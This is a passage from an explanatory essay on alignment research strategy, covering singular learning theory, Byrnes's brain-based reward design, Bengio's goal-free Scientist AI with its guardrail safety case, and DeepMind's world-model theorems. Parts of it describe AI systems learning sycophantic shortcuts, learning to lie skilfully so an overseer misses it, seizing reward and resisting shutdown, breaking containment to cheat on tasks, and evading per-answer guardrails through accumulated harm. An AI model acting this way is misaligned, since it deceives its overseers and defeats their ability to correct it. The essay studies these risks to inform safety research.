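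In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this to alignment. Suppose the accurate solution is the behaviour that designers intended, and the simple one is a shortcut that satisfies nearly all the training examples, such as agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. Training could settle on the shortcut even if the intended behaviour had the lowest possible loss on the designers' data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a model to run on a phone also trades accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

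The two solutions may also have the same loss. Suppose a network learns to judge whether brackets balance, and every unbalanced string in its training data has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network that only counts brackets does as well in training as one that checks how they nest. The string ")(" would distinguish the two, but only if someone thought to include it. When the losses are equal, the formula favours the solution with the lower λ, however large n becomes.

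The simpler solution is sometimes the better one. In an experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, Carroll and co-authors trained transformers on regression problems. The networks first approached a simple solution that generalized, and later moved to a more complex one that had memorized the training problems. This is some evidence that ordinary training comes to favor different solutions over time, as the Bayesian learner does with more data, though in this case more training led to a worse solution.

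The theorem is about Bayesian learning, not gradient descent, and it describes the limit as n goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that its error at realistic amounts of data might be exponentially large in the number of parameters. The theorem also requires the free directions to be exactly free. In the model y = (a + b)x, suppose the difference between a and b also had a tiny effect on the loss. With enough data λ would be 1, but with any practical amount the model would behave as if λ were 1/2. A real network may have millions of nearly free directions, so the theorem's coefficient may not be the one that matters in practice.

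### What researchers have measured in language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by jostling the trained parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which relates the coefficient to how far one can compress a network, describes the method for transformers. An algorithm moves the parameters at random while the loss pulls them downhill and a second force keeps them near where they started. The estimate is

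λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where β controls how strongly the loss pulls. If nβ is 10,000 and the average loss rises from 2.000 to 2.005, the estimate is 50. When the data pin down more directions, the same jostling does more damage.

No one can explain why the method works as well as it does. Murfet called it a mystery that the random walk gives accurate values even for deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network for which theorists know the correct values. The method can also be slow. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that the walk needs many passes through the data to converge, and proposes a different measure of volume that needs only a few samples.

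Much of this work comes from Timaeus, a non-profit that researchers including Murfet and Jesse Hoogland set up in 2023 to apply singular learning theory to alignment. Timaeus reported that in 2024 it extended its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that this removed its biggest concern about whether they were practical.

The coefficient is a single number, so it gives little information about what a network has learned. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore use a more detailed measure called a susceptibility, which estimates how one component of the network would respond to a slight shift in the data, for example towards legal text or computer code. They can also divide the response into contributions from individual tokens. In a small language model, the pattern of responses separated components with different functions, such as those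 that continue a repeated sequence.

Gordon, Murfet and colleagues used the same idea in *Towards Spectroscopy* to group tokens that affect a model in similar ways. In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, they found hundreds of groups, ranging from basic syntax to the conventions of particular subjects. The groups remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Measurements like these are good evidence that the theory can detect real structure, but they are far from showing whether a model is safe. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* compares them with mechanistic interpretability, where researchers work largely by hand, one task at a time. The geometric measurements are automatic and can be repeated throughout training, but they don't identify which computation has changed. They are also hard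 to check in a large language model, because nobody has an independent list of the mechanisms inside.

*Patterning* (2026) addresses the inverse problem of finding training data that would produce a desired structure. For example, a developer might adjust the data until the algorithm that checks how brackets nest has a lower λ than the one that counts them. This is probably the most direct way singular learning theory could help alignment. There is no public evidence that a company has used it to align a deployed model, so by the standard in the first section it is still a hope.

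### Why governments and donors fund it as alignment research

The case for treating this as alignment work is that most current methods, including RLHF, shape the training data and leave the training process to turn the data into behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that nobody understands that process well enough to be confident about how an advanced system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. They cite research in which further training easily undid a model's safety training, which suggests that the safety training had made only shallow changes.

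*Learning Theory*, part of UK AISI's Alignment Project agenda, gives a similar reason. A model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely, because its circumstances change, an attacker finds a bad prompt, the reward was wrong or human oversight fails. UK AISI regards these as failures of learning that theory could help predict. If a developer could forecast when a model was likely to start scheming, or which learning-rate schedule would push it towards harmful behaviour, it could intervene before doing damage or wasting money.

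Some questions on the agenda mainly concern safety. One is how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints when a developer keeps training it on new material, and whether theorists can bound that rate. Another concerns debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human can judge the answer. A proof that honesty is the best strategy in equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the trained systems will be honest if training never gets close to that equilibrium. Learning theory might show whether it does.

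UK AISI also asks questions that would interest any AI company, including why certain batch sizes and learning rates work best, what determines the exponents in scaling laws, and how momentum improves training. Like Kosoy, it wants an efficient version of Solomonoff's prior. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, though this doesn't show that the company expects better products from it. The agenda doesn't separate benefits to safety from benefits to products.

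Another argument for the subject is aimed at people who would otherwise work on agent foundations because they worry that alignment methods found by trial and error will stop working on more capable systems. Some alignment researchers share this worry but think agent foundations is the wrong response. Research is easier when it assumes more about future AI, but it is also more likely to be irrelevant because an assumption is false. It may be too much to assume that future systems will resemble today's language models, but researchers who assume only that they will be agents of some kind can prove or test very little. The assumption that they will be neural networks is in between, and researchers can already study neural networks.

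A science of deep learning could also address the problem of getting the intended goal into a network trained by gradient descent. Agent foundations, which studies agents in general, can do little about this problem because it arises only from the way developers build AI.

The best reply is that neural networks might not be the last kind of AI. A well-aligned network might design a successor that works on quite different principles, and human values would have to survive that change too. Even without such a change, a science of deep learning can't determine which goals a system ought to have. Deep learning theory does seem more promising if AGI is close, because the first AGI systems will then almost certainly be neural networks. Agent foundations looks better the longer one expects the transition to AGI to take.

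### Control over generalization is also a capability

Timaeus's founding post, *Announcing Timaeus*, admits that fundamental progress could speed up capabilities in the medium term, and promises institutional safeguards. *SLT for AI Safety* (2025) says that developers use essentially the same methods to align models as to make them more capable, apart from the choice of data. If that is right, a tool for choosing data that teach a network honesty would probably also help a company teach one programming.

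In a small precedent from mechanistic interpretability, people who wanted to build better networks used research on how existing ones work. The design of Hyena, a 2023 alternative to the attention mechanism in transformers, was guided partly by simple tests that grew out of research on how language models continue repeated sequences. The harm was slight, since Hyena hasn't displaced attention in the leading models.

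In the AXRP interview, Murfet said that a theory of learning will hasten AGI very little if developers can get there without any deep new insight. But if progress is going to stall until somebody understands learning better, he said, the theory might end the stall by helping people design better architectures. He thought the first case fit the evidence better, since deep learning had needed "essentially no theory" so far, but he would have to reconsider if progress plateaued.

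Murfet's interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that one has to ask the same question about alignment. Theory is clearly worth pursuing if alignment needs it and capabilities don't, and clearly dangerous in the opposite case. If both need it or neither does, one has to compare rates of progress. Murfet suspects that alignment does need theory and that AI companies underestimate this. He thinks deep learning succeeded because it was in some sense easy, so its success is poor evidence that the same methods will solve alignment.

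The history of scaling laws and optimizers mostly supports Murfet's view of the past, but it is weaker evidence about the future, since developers may have managed without theory only because nobody had a good one. Murfet is also less certain than his argument suggests. He has no systematic way to weigh the two effects, and he warned that theory doesn't deliver insight in proportion to effort, so a single breakthrough could make his answer look foolish within six months. Soares similarly warned that unusual research has a small chance of shortening timelines by a lot.

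Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the present to the early days of steam power. Engineers built working engines by tinkering, but as pressures rose and people died in accidents, safety came to depend on a deeper understanding of thermodynamics. The analogy also supports the critics, because thermodynamics made engines more powerful as well as safer. Sadi Carnot, who founded the subject in 1824, wanted to know how much work an engine could get from its fuel.

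They also accept that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. The research could still produce partial results, which might be enough to improve capabilities. A company gains from a method that makes a model better on average, but ruling out a rare catastrophe requires a much more complete theory.

By Murfet's own test, the research looks less dangerous than it did in 2024, because AI has kept improving without a theoretical breakthrough. But that progress has also left the theory less time to help. In June 2026, members of Timaeus and of UK AISI's alignment team founded a non-profit called Resolution, which expects that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and plans to use AI systems to speed up its research. Resolution describes what singular learning theory might provide as knobs without their settings. The theory could show when and where to intervene in training,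 but other alignment research would have to determine what behaviour to aim for. This makes the theory hard to classify, because people with different aims could use it equally well.

The work has also grown. Timaeus began with a $142,000 grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant the funder's biggest yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). A well-funded organisation that wants to influence how companies train their models can't count on the obscurity that reassured Soares about agent foundations.

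Resolution says it won't do large training runs and will publish openly by default after a review for dual uses. This publication policy is much less restrictive than MIRI's 2018 policy. In its announcement, Resolution doesn't explain what would fail the review. The hardest results to judge will be those that give developers more control over what a network learns.

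## Learning and steering in the brain

Byrnes comes closer than anyone else to holding both halves of the rule. He bases his view on a division of the human brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies its motives.

### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), part of his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region learns from scratch. A region that learns from scratch sends out useless signals at first, like a neural network with random parameters, and becomes useful only through experience. He thinks these regions, which include the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, make up over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, and he calls them the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits follow instructions in the genome, such as "when I'm cold, get goosebumps".

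The Steering Subsystem also sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes calls the sources of these rewards innate drives. A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex may run roughly similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's brainstem rewards things like high social status.

Research on the Learning Subsystem is theory of learning as the rule uses the term. Research on the Steering Subsystem is about where an agent's goals come from. This is only part of the theory of agency, because agency also involves planning, and people plan with a world model they learn in the cortex.

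### The evidence for the division

The brain processes visual input in both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem. Byrnes thinks both are necessary. An expanding dark shape overhead often means a bird is attacking, so mice have an innate circuit that makes them run. That circuit can't get its input from the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns from scratch and the genome can't specify which neurons will represent dark shapes. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for smells, with one pathway for learning and another for innate reactions.

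Atlases of brain cells provide some independent support. In 2023, Zizhen Yao and colleagues grouped about four million mouse brain cells by their active genes into more than 5,300 clusters. They found more types of neuron in the lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus and most of the brainstem, than in the upper part, which includes the cortex. The same year, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues also reported high diversity in regions of the human brainstem. We would expect this if Byrnes is right, because a learning algorithm can repeat one circuit many times, while each innate reaction needs its own wiring.

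The atlases don't show that the cortex learns from scratch, though. A region with few cell types could still have useful connections at birth, and the brainstem may need many types because it controls so many organs.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's account a remarkable synthesis, but many researchers reject part of it. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026), Byrnes says most evolutionary psychologists disagree with him, including Steven Pinker, who thinks the cortex has innate modules for particular subjects. If Pinker is right, some of what people know about each other may be built into the cortex, and researchers couldn't study learning as separately from motives as Byrnes hopes.

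### Which half to understand first

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, particularly how they produce social instincts, and the cortex second, ideally after a very long gap. If researchers understand the cortex first, developers will have algorithms capable of AGI and may want to make them compassionate, but won't know how.

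Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex to build AI, divides the brain in much the same way. According to Byrnes, Hawkins argues that reverse-engineering the cortex is safe because a cortex by itself, like a map on a table, has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Someone will attach a source of rewards to it, and whether the result is safe depends on what that source rewards.

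Neuroscientists are mostly working in the order that Byrnes fears. He estimates that almost all the best researchers with a knack for AI work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They study how rewards change what an animal has learned, but seldom how its brain calculates the rewards. The cortex may also be easier to understand, because it is fairly uniform, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits that do different jobs.

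Nobody has yet made an AI system safer by copying a circuit from the hypothalamus, but there is some evidence that knowledge of the cortex helps capabilities. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima modelled an image-recognition network on discoveries about the visual cortex, and the convolutional networks that led the field in the 2010s used the same basic design. But engineers did most of the later work by trial and error, and they might have reached the design without neuroscience, since it makes sense to look for the same pattern everywhere in an image.

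Byrnes applies his argument to connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. He thinks a map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, like the parameters of a trained network, and reveals the learning algorithm only indirectly. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would show innate circuits directly. He therefore expects better maps to help alignment more than capabilities. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also want maps of the deep structures involved in reward and social behaviour, which the existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes most attempts to copy a brain into a computer, but allows that connectomics may do more good than harm.

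The maps may come too late to be useful. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of an adult fruit fly's brain replied that mapping even a mouse brain would take roughly a decade, and called that estimate somewhat optimistic. Researchers would then have to work out what the circuits do, probably with further experiments.

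### Curiosity as a capability

The Steering Subsystem also contains things that an AGI developer would need. *Two subsystems* sorts the possible drives roughly as follows:

| Drives | Examples | Does AGI need them? |
|---|---|---|
| Those that general intelligence depends on | Curiosity, perhaps attention to people and language | Probably, at least early in training |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, hunger, fear of spiders | No |
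| Drives that no animal has | Increasing a bank balance | No, but developers will probably try them |

Byrnes's evidence about curiosity comes partly from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A player scores no points until they get past several hazards and reach a key. A program that moves at random almost never reaches it, so ordinary reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind added a bonus of roughly β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in similar situations and β sets the bonus's size. If β is 1, the first visit to a room earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, so the agent gets more reward by looking for new rooms. Their agent explored much more of the game than one without the bonus. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI used a related method to beat the average human score.

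This is a counterexample to the rule, because an idea about what an agent should want made AI more capable. But these researchers didn't need to understand the hypothalamus, and curiosity already has a large literature in machine learning and psychology. Byrnes also thinks a drive to attend to human speech would be easy to make, since it requires only a program that recognises speech. Publishing more about how the brain produces these drives would therefore probably do little to speed up AGI.

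Curiosity can also be dangerous, since an AI might satisfy its curiosity instead of doing what people want. Byrnes suspects that developers could switch off the curiosity drive after early training. By then the agent would have learned that new information helps it reach its other goals, so it would keep seeking it anyway.

His ordering argument is stronger for social instincts than for the Steering Subsystem as a whole. He argues that general intelligence doesn't require normal social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths can understand science and carry out elaborate plans. This is good evidence about individuals, but sociopaths learn from a culture that more cooperative people built. A company that wants thousands of AI agents to work together might find social drives useful, in which case research on those drives would also help capabilities.

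### Reward function design

Byrnes has recently focused more on AI than on neuroscience. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls for much more research on what to reward. The reward function is a small part of a program, but it has a huge effect on what the program learns. A program learning to play Othello would become very good at losing if it got +1 for losing and −1 for winning. Yet he finds that a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends only a few paragraphs on choosing the reward, and the rest on how to maximise it.

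One of his examples shows why the choice is hard. Penalising an AI for lying can teach it to lie better, because the penalty applies only when someone catches the lie. Suppose a lie earns an extra 0.5 but is penalised by 1 if the overseer catches it. If the overseer catches 60 per cent of lies, the agent loses 0.1 per lie on average. It could avoid this loss by not lying. But if it learned to lie so well that the overseer caught only 30 per cent, it would gain an average of 0.2 per lie, so training would favour skilful lying over honesty.

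*Reward Function Design*, a companion piece, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents. It is hard to explain how these instincts work, because the hypothalamus and brainstem have no direct access to concepts such as friendship or debt. People learn these concepts in the cortex, and the genome doesn't specify which neurons will represent them. In *My AGI safety research* (2024), Byrnes proposes that people briefly and automatically simulate what others feel, and that innate circuits respond to the simulation. For example, seeing someone get punched in the stomach may activate some of the same learned patterns as being punched yourself.

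If that is right, researchers can't fully explain social instincts without knowing something about how the cortex represents other people, which makes it harder to study the two subsystems in Byrnes's preferred order. He was also surprised to find that compassion and spite seem to share a mechanism. Someone who learned to build one into an AI might therefore learn to build the other.

By the end of 2025, Byrnes had two rough plans for aligning brain-like AGI, and *My AGI safety research* (December 2025) expresses serious doubts about both. One is to shape the AI's desires directly, for example by making it want to obey the law. He worries that those desires won't survive as the AI keeps learning and thinking of new options. The other is to give it a reward function based on human social instincts. His main concern is that these instincts may produce good behaviour only in agents that think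 at human speed and live in a society where no one has too much power. He returned to this second plan in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026).

### Deciding what to publish

Byrnes thinks the AI research most dangerous to publish is obscure theoretical neuroscience, even though its models do nothing very impressive. Beren Millidge had suggested calling an idea hazardous only if there is strong evidence that, among other things, it works in real systems at scale. Byrnes objects that this test would miss the early stages of a new kind of AI. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, rocket fuel would be an important advance, but it wouldn't make any aeroplane faster. Similarly, one piece of an explanation of the brain may have no use until researchers find the others.

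When an idea would help both alignment and capabilities, Byrnes asks whether capabilities researchers will probably find and publish it before AGI arrives. If so, he thinks it may be best to keep quiet and work on something else until they do. Waiting also avoids wasting effort on ideas that turn out to be wrong. He also considers the audience, because a famous researcher's lecture or a working program spreads an idea much further than a stranger's remark.

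This approach makes more sense when alignment researchers have other useful work to do in the meantime. It would have suited Christiano's work on RLHF less, since he expected later research to build on it.

### If AGI isn't brain-like

The ordering argument is much weaker for people who expect AGI to come from language models. Byrnes guesses that these models will plateau before AGI, though he admitted in December 2025 that they hadn't yet, and they have improved since. *My research agenda and work* argues that developers are more likely to reach AI capable of taking over by adding abilities such as continuous learning to language models.

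Suppose language models would lead to AGI in 12 years and brain research would lead to it in 20 (both numbers are invented). A discovery about the cortex that shortened the brain research route to 15 years wouldn't bring AGI any closer, because language models would still lead to it first. But if progress on language models stalled, the same discovery would make AGI arrive five years sooner. Someone who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a stall should expect the discovery to bring AGI forward by 1.5 years on average, which is more than the whole margin in Soares's toy model.

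Research on reward functions could be useful whether AGI resembles language models or the brain, although Byrnes doubts that what works for one will work for the other. He thinks language models get their abilities mostly by imitating people, which makes them easier to align but less able to work things out for themselves. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* replied that many of the questions are the same for both. Developers already train language models with rewards that another model assigns by interpreting written principles, and reinforcement learning is becoming a larger part of their training. The lying example supports the commenter's point, since a model that grades answers can penalise only the lies it detects.

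Maps of the hypothalamus would be less useful if AGI came from language models, which have no equivalent circuits. Discoveries about the cortex could still matter, because people learn continuously and developers are looking for ways to make language models do the same.

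## Yoshua Bengio's proposal to build predictors without agency

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning, thinks agency is what makes advanced AI dangerous. He wants researchers to build systems that are extremely good at learning and prediction but have no goals. His proposal seems to favor advancing the theory of learning and leaving the theory of agency alone.

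### Why Bengio blames agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish understanding the world from agency, the ability to change it to achieve goals. People have both, so developers who copy human abilities tend to build AI with both. An AI that knows how to disable its off switch is dangerous mainly if it has a goal that it couldn't achieve while switched off.

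Most goals would give an AI such a reason. An agent trying to cure a disease can do more with extra computers, and nothing after someone turns it off. Its goal may also differ from the one its designers intended. Bengio and colleagues cite a result, from a paper Hutter co-wrote, that the best strategy for a reward-maximising agent is to seize control of its reward and then protect itself, if it can.

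Developers may create agency by accident. A language model first learns to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes lie. RLHF then rewards its responses for their effect on a human judge. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio discussed cases of misalignment from that year, including agents that broke out of containment to cheat on their tasks.

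The 2025 paper appeals to the precautionary principle rather than estimating how likely a catastrophe is. The principle is that people should assess a risk carefully before taking it if the harm could be extreme and nobody knows the odds. This principle supports building predictors only if they are safer than agents.

### How a system without goals is meant to be useful

The proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model produces theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose the system gives one theory of a disease a 60 per cent chance and another 40 per cent. If a drug has a 90 per cent chance of working under the first theory and 20 per cent under the second, the answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 per cent. A system that used only the more probable theory would answer 90 per cent. If the probabilities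 are calibrated, about 62 per cent of the claims given this probability will be true.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to speed up their research, and AI researchers could use it to help design smarter systems more safely. It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the risky ones. Their proposal therefore allows for agents, and they also suggest making agents safer by limiting their knowledge, their range of actions or how far ahead they can plan.

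Most of the available data is human writing, and a system that learned to continue it might pick up the writers' goals. The 2026 paper proposes labeling the data to prevent this. If a Flat Earth Society page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the training data records only that the society made this claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate variable, which the system must consider as one possible explanation of why someone wrote it. Similarly, the system treats a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about the story's author, and has no reason to continue the begging. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations are labeled as facts.

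Training must also not reward the system for the effects of its predictions. Suppose a bank has a 50 per cent chance of failing if the system forecasts 50 per cent, but a forecast of 99 per cent would start a panic and raise the chance to 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but under the usual loss, −log p, the first has an average loss of 0.69 and the second only 0.06, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. Continuing to train the system on the outcomes of its published forecasts would therefore teach it to cause panics.

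Bengio and colleagues therefore train the predictor on a fixed dataset, so the effects of a forecast never feed back into the same training run. They call this consequence-invariance. The system can still predict what would happen if somebody published a given forecast. If either of two forecasts would come true once published, separate code chooses between them using criteria that people have written and can audit, such as preferring the less harmful one.

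The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the system's forecasts influence the direction. Nothing in the past distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant system has to treat them as mirror images. It can't steer the marker to +5 from wherever it is, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it could still steer the marker back to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The definition therefore excludes many but not all hidden goals.

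### What LawZero has shown

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial funding at $40 million, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* gives $30 million. By January 2026 Bengio was much more hopeful than three years earlier. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he had become convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals.

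LawZero announced its mathematical safety case in July 2026, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The main theorem concerns the risk that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. At any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped into bands by how far they are from the ideal answers. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

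The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to show that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the system acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to miss the danger in 100 conversational turns with each user. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

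But errors with a common cause aren't independent. A predictor built on the mistaken assumption that gradual pressure never harms healthy people might make all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million did so, R would be at least 10^−6. Bengio and colleagues say that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without it they have much less reason to think R is tiny. They argue that C is small because training gives no direct reward for causing harm. But training could still favour a dangerous predictor for another reason, for instance because it is simpler, which singular learning theory suggests can happen.

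They propose testing the claim by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but it could still be false if the search found none. They suggest, for example, a random walk through the parameters, much like the one researchers use to estimate the learning coefficient.

The guardrail also doesn't limit the combined effect of many answers. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the system releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds by 0.1. Every answer passes the check, but if the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which takes a one-in-a-million risk to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that safety over a whole deployment is an extra assumption.

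The paper describes a design and lists what its data labelling must achieve, but it gives no finished algorithm for the labelling and leaves testing on real data to future work. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said that open-source models would help train its system, but the 2026 design doesn't start from a pretrained language model. Experiments that do start from one could still provide some evidence for the approach. By the standard in the first section, the safety case is a precisely stated hope and not yet a use.

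### Building agents and understanding them

The rule is about which theory to advance, while Bengio warns about which systems to build. Someone can oppose building powerful general agents and still want to understand them very well, just as one can oppose making viruses more contagious and still want to know what makes them contagious.

Bengio's proposal depends on an understanding of agency. His reasons for fearing agents, such as the incentive to tamper with rewards, come largely from the theory of agency. A guardrail has to predict how a deceptive agent will behave. The system also has to predict a world that includes its own forecasts, which is a form of the problem in *Embedded Agency*, a work that Bengio and colleagues cite. Consequence-invariance is also an attempt to define what it means for a system not to steer the world.

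This removes most of the conflict with the rule's claim about agency, though knowing what makes viruses contagious can also help someone make a worse virus. The claim about learning is harder to reconcile with the proposal. Scientist AI needs an efficient way to approximate Bayesian reasoning over a huge range of causal models, with a prior that favours short descriptions. That is close to the practical version of Solomonoff's prior that Kosoy and UK AISI want, and a company could use it to make any AI more capable. Bengio wants that gain in capability as long as it comes without goals, so his plan works only if capability can be separated from goals.

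### How to extract a world model from an agent

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind concern whether prediction and agency can be separated. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simple kind of world, an agent can't become good at many tasks without learning to predict its environment.

Their world has a finite number of states, which the agent can see. In each state s the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is a table of estimates of these probabilities, one for every combination of s, a and s′.

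Each of the agent's goals consists of subgoals to achieve in order, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. For example, going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher has a depth of 2. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent achieves it at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that this bound holds for every goal up to depth n, but makes no assumption about how the agent works or how it was trained.

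Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens on 30 per cent of pushes. We don't know that figure and want to learn it from the robot's choices.

1. Give the robot a choice between two bets on ten pushes. If it first presses a red button, the door must open at most k times. If it first presses a blue button, the door must open more than k times.
2. Set k to 0 and see which button the robot presses. The door will almost certainly open at least once in ten pushes, so a competent robot presses blue.
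3. Raise k by one and ask again, and continue until the robot changes to red.
4. Divide the value of k at the change by ten. The result is the estimate of the probability.

| k | Chance of winning with red | Chance of winning with blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect robot changes to red at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must also change at 3, because choosing the worse bet at 2 or 3 would lower its chance of success too much. With a failure rate of 0.5 it could change at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate might be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. We only have to observe the first button press, so the robot never needs to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome fills in the whole table.

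More pushes give a finer estimate, but they also make the goal deeper. Each push adds two subgoals, one to reach the door and push it and one to get the right outcome, and the button adds one more. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. In general the error satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.153 at depth 21 and at most 0.015 at depth 2,001, which allows 1,000 pushes. The bound shrinks with depth even if the agent often fails. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.046 at depth 2,001. So an agent that can pursue very long goals, even unreliably, must have learned a good deal about its world.

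The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 2,001 with δ = 0.1 is 0.00105, which is larger than P, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Rare disasters are the events a safety researcher would most want the model to include.

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a model of its world. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. This gives some support to Bengio's suggestion to limit how far ahead agents plan, since a short-sighted agent can be competent without knowing much about its world.

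Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the bound.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything or that choose partly at random. Real agents are better at some tasks than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines which individual transitions an agent's performance shows it has learned.

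The other theorem, which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published in 2024, concerns changes in the environment rather than new goals. They proved that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose a lamp and a light sensor always switch on together. A robot can predict both without knowing which causes the other, and that is enough to reach goals in that room. But if somebody covers the sensor, the robot needs to know that the lamp doesn't depend on it to predict that the lamp will still switch on. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

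### A predictor need not be an agent

The theorems show that a competent general agent must contain a predictive model, but they don't show that a predictor must be an agent. For example, the table of probabilities for the door contains no preference about whether the door opens.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older methods. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy. Their own method recovers the model from a policy and a goal. The same model can be combined with any goal, which supports Bengio's view that knowledge and goals are separable in principle.

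Knowledge is much harder to separate from agency in research strategy. Richens and colleagues point out that if every general agent needs an accurate model of the world, then building such an agent is at least as hard as learning to predict the world. Someone who builds an excellent predictor has therefore done much of the work of building an excellent agent. By Soares's measure, building the predictor could bring AGI closer even if the predictor is safe.

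The result could also directly help both capabilities and safety research. For capabilities, Richens and colleagues think it removes a main reason for trying to build general agents without explicit world models. For safety, they suggest extracting a world model from an agent that people don't understand and using it to check the agent's plans. Both are proposals, and the second would need methods that work in far larger worlds than the one they used in their tests.

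### Turning a predictor into an agent

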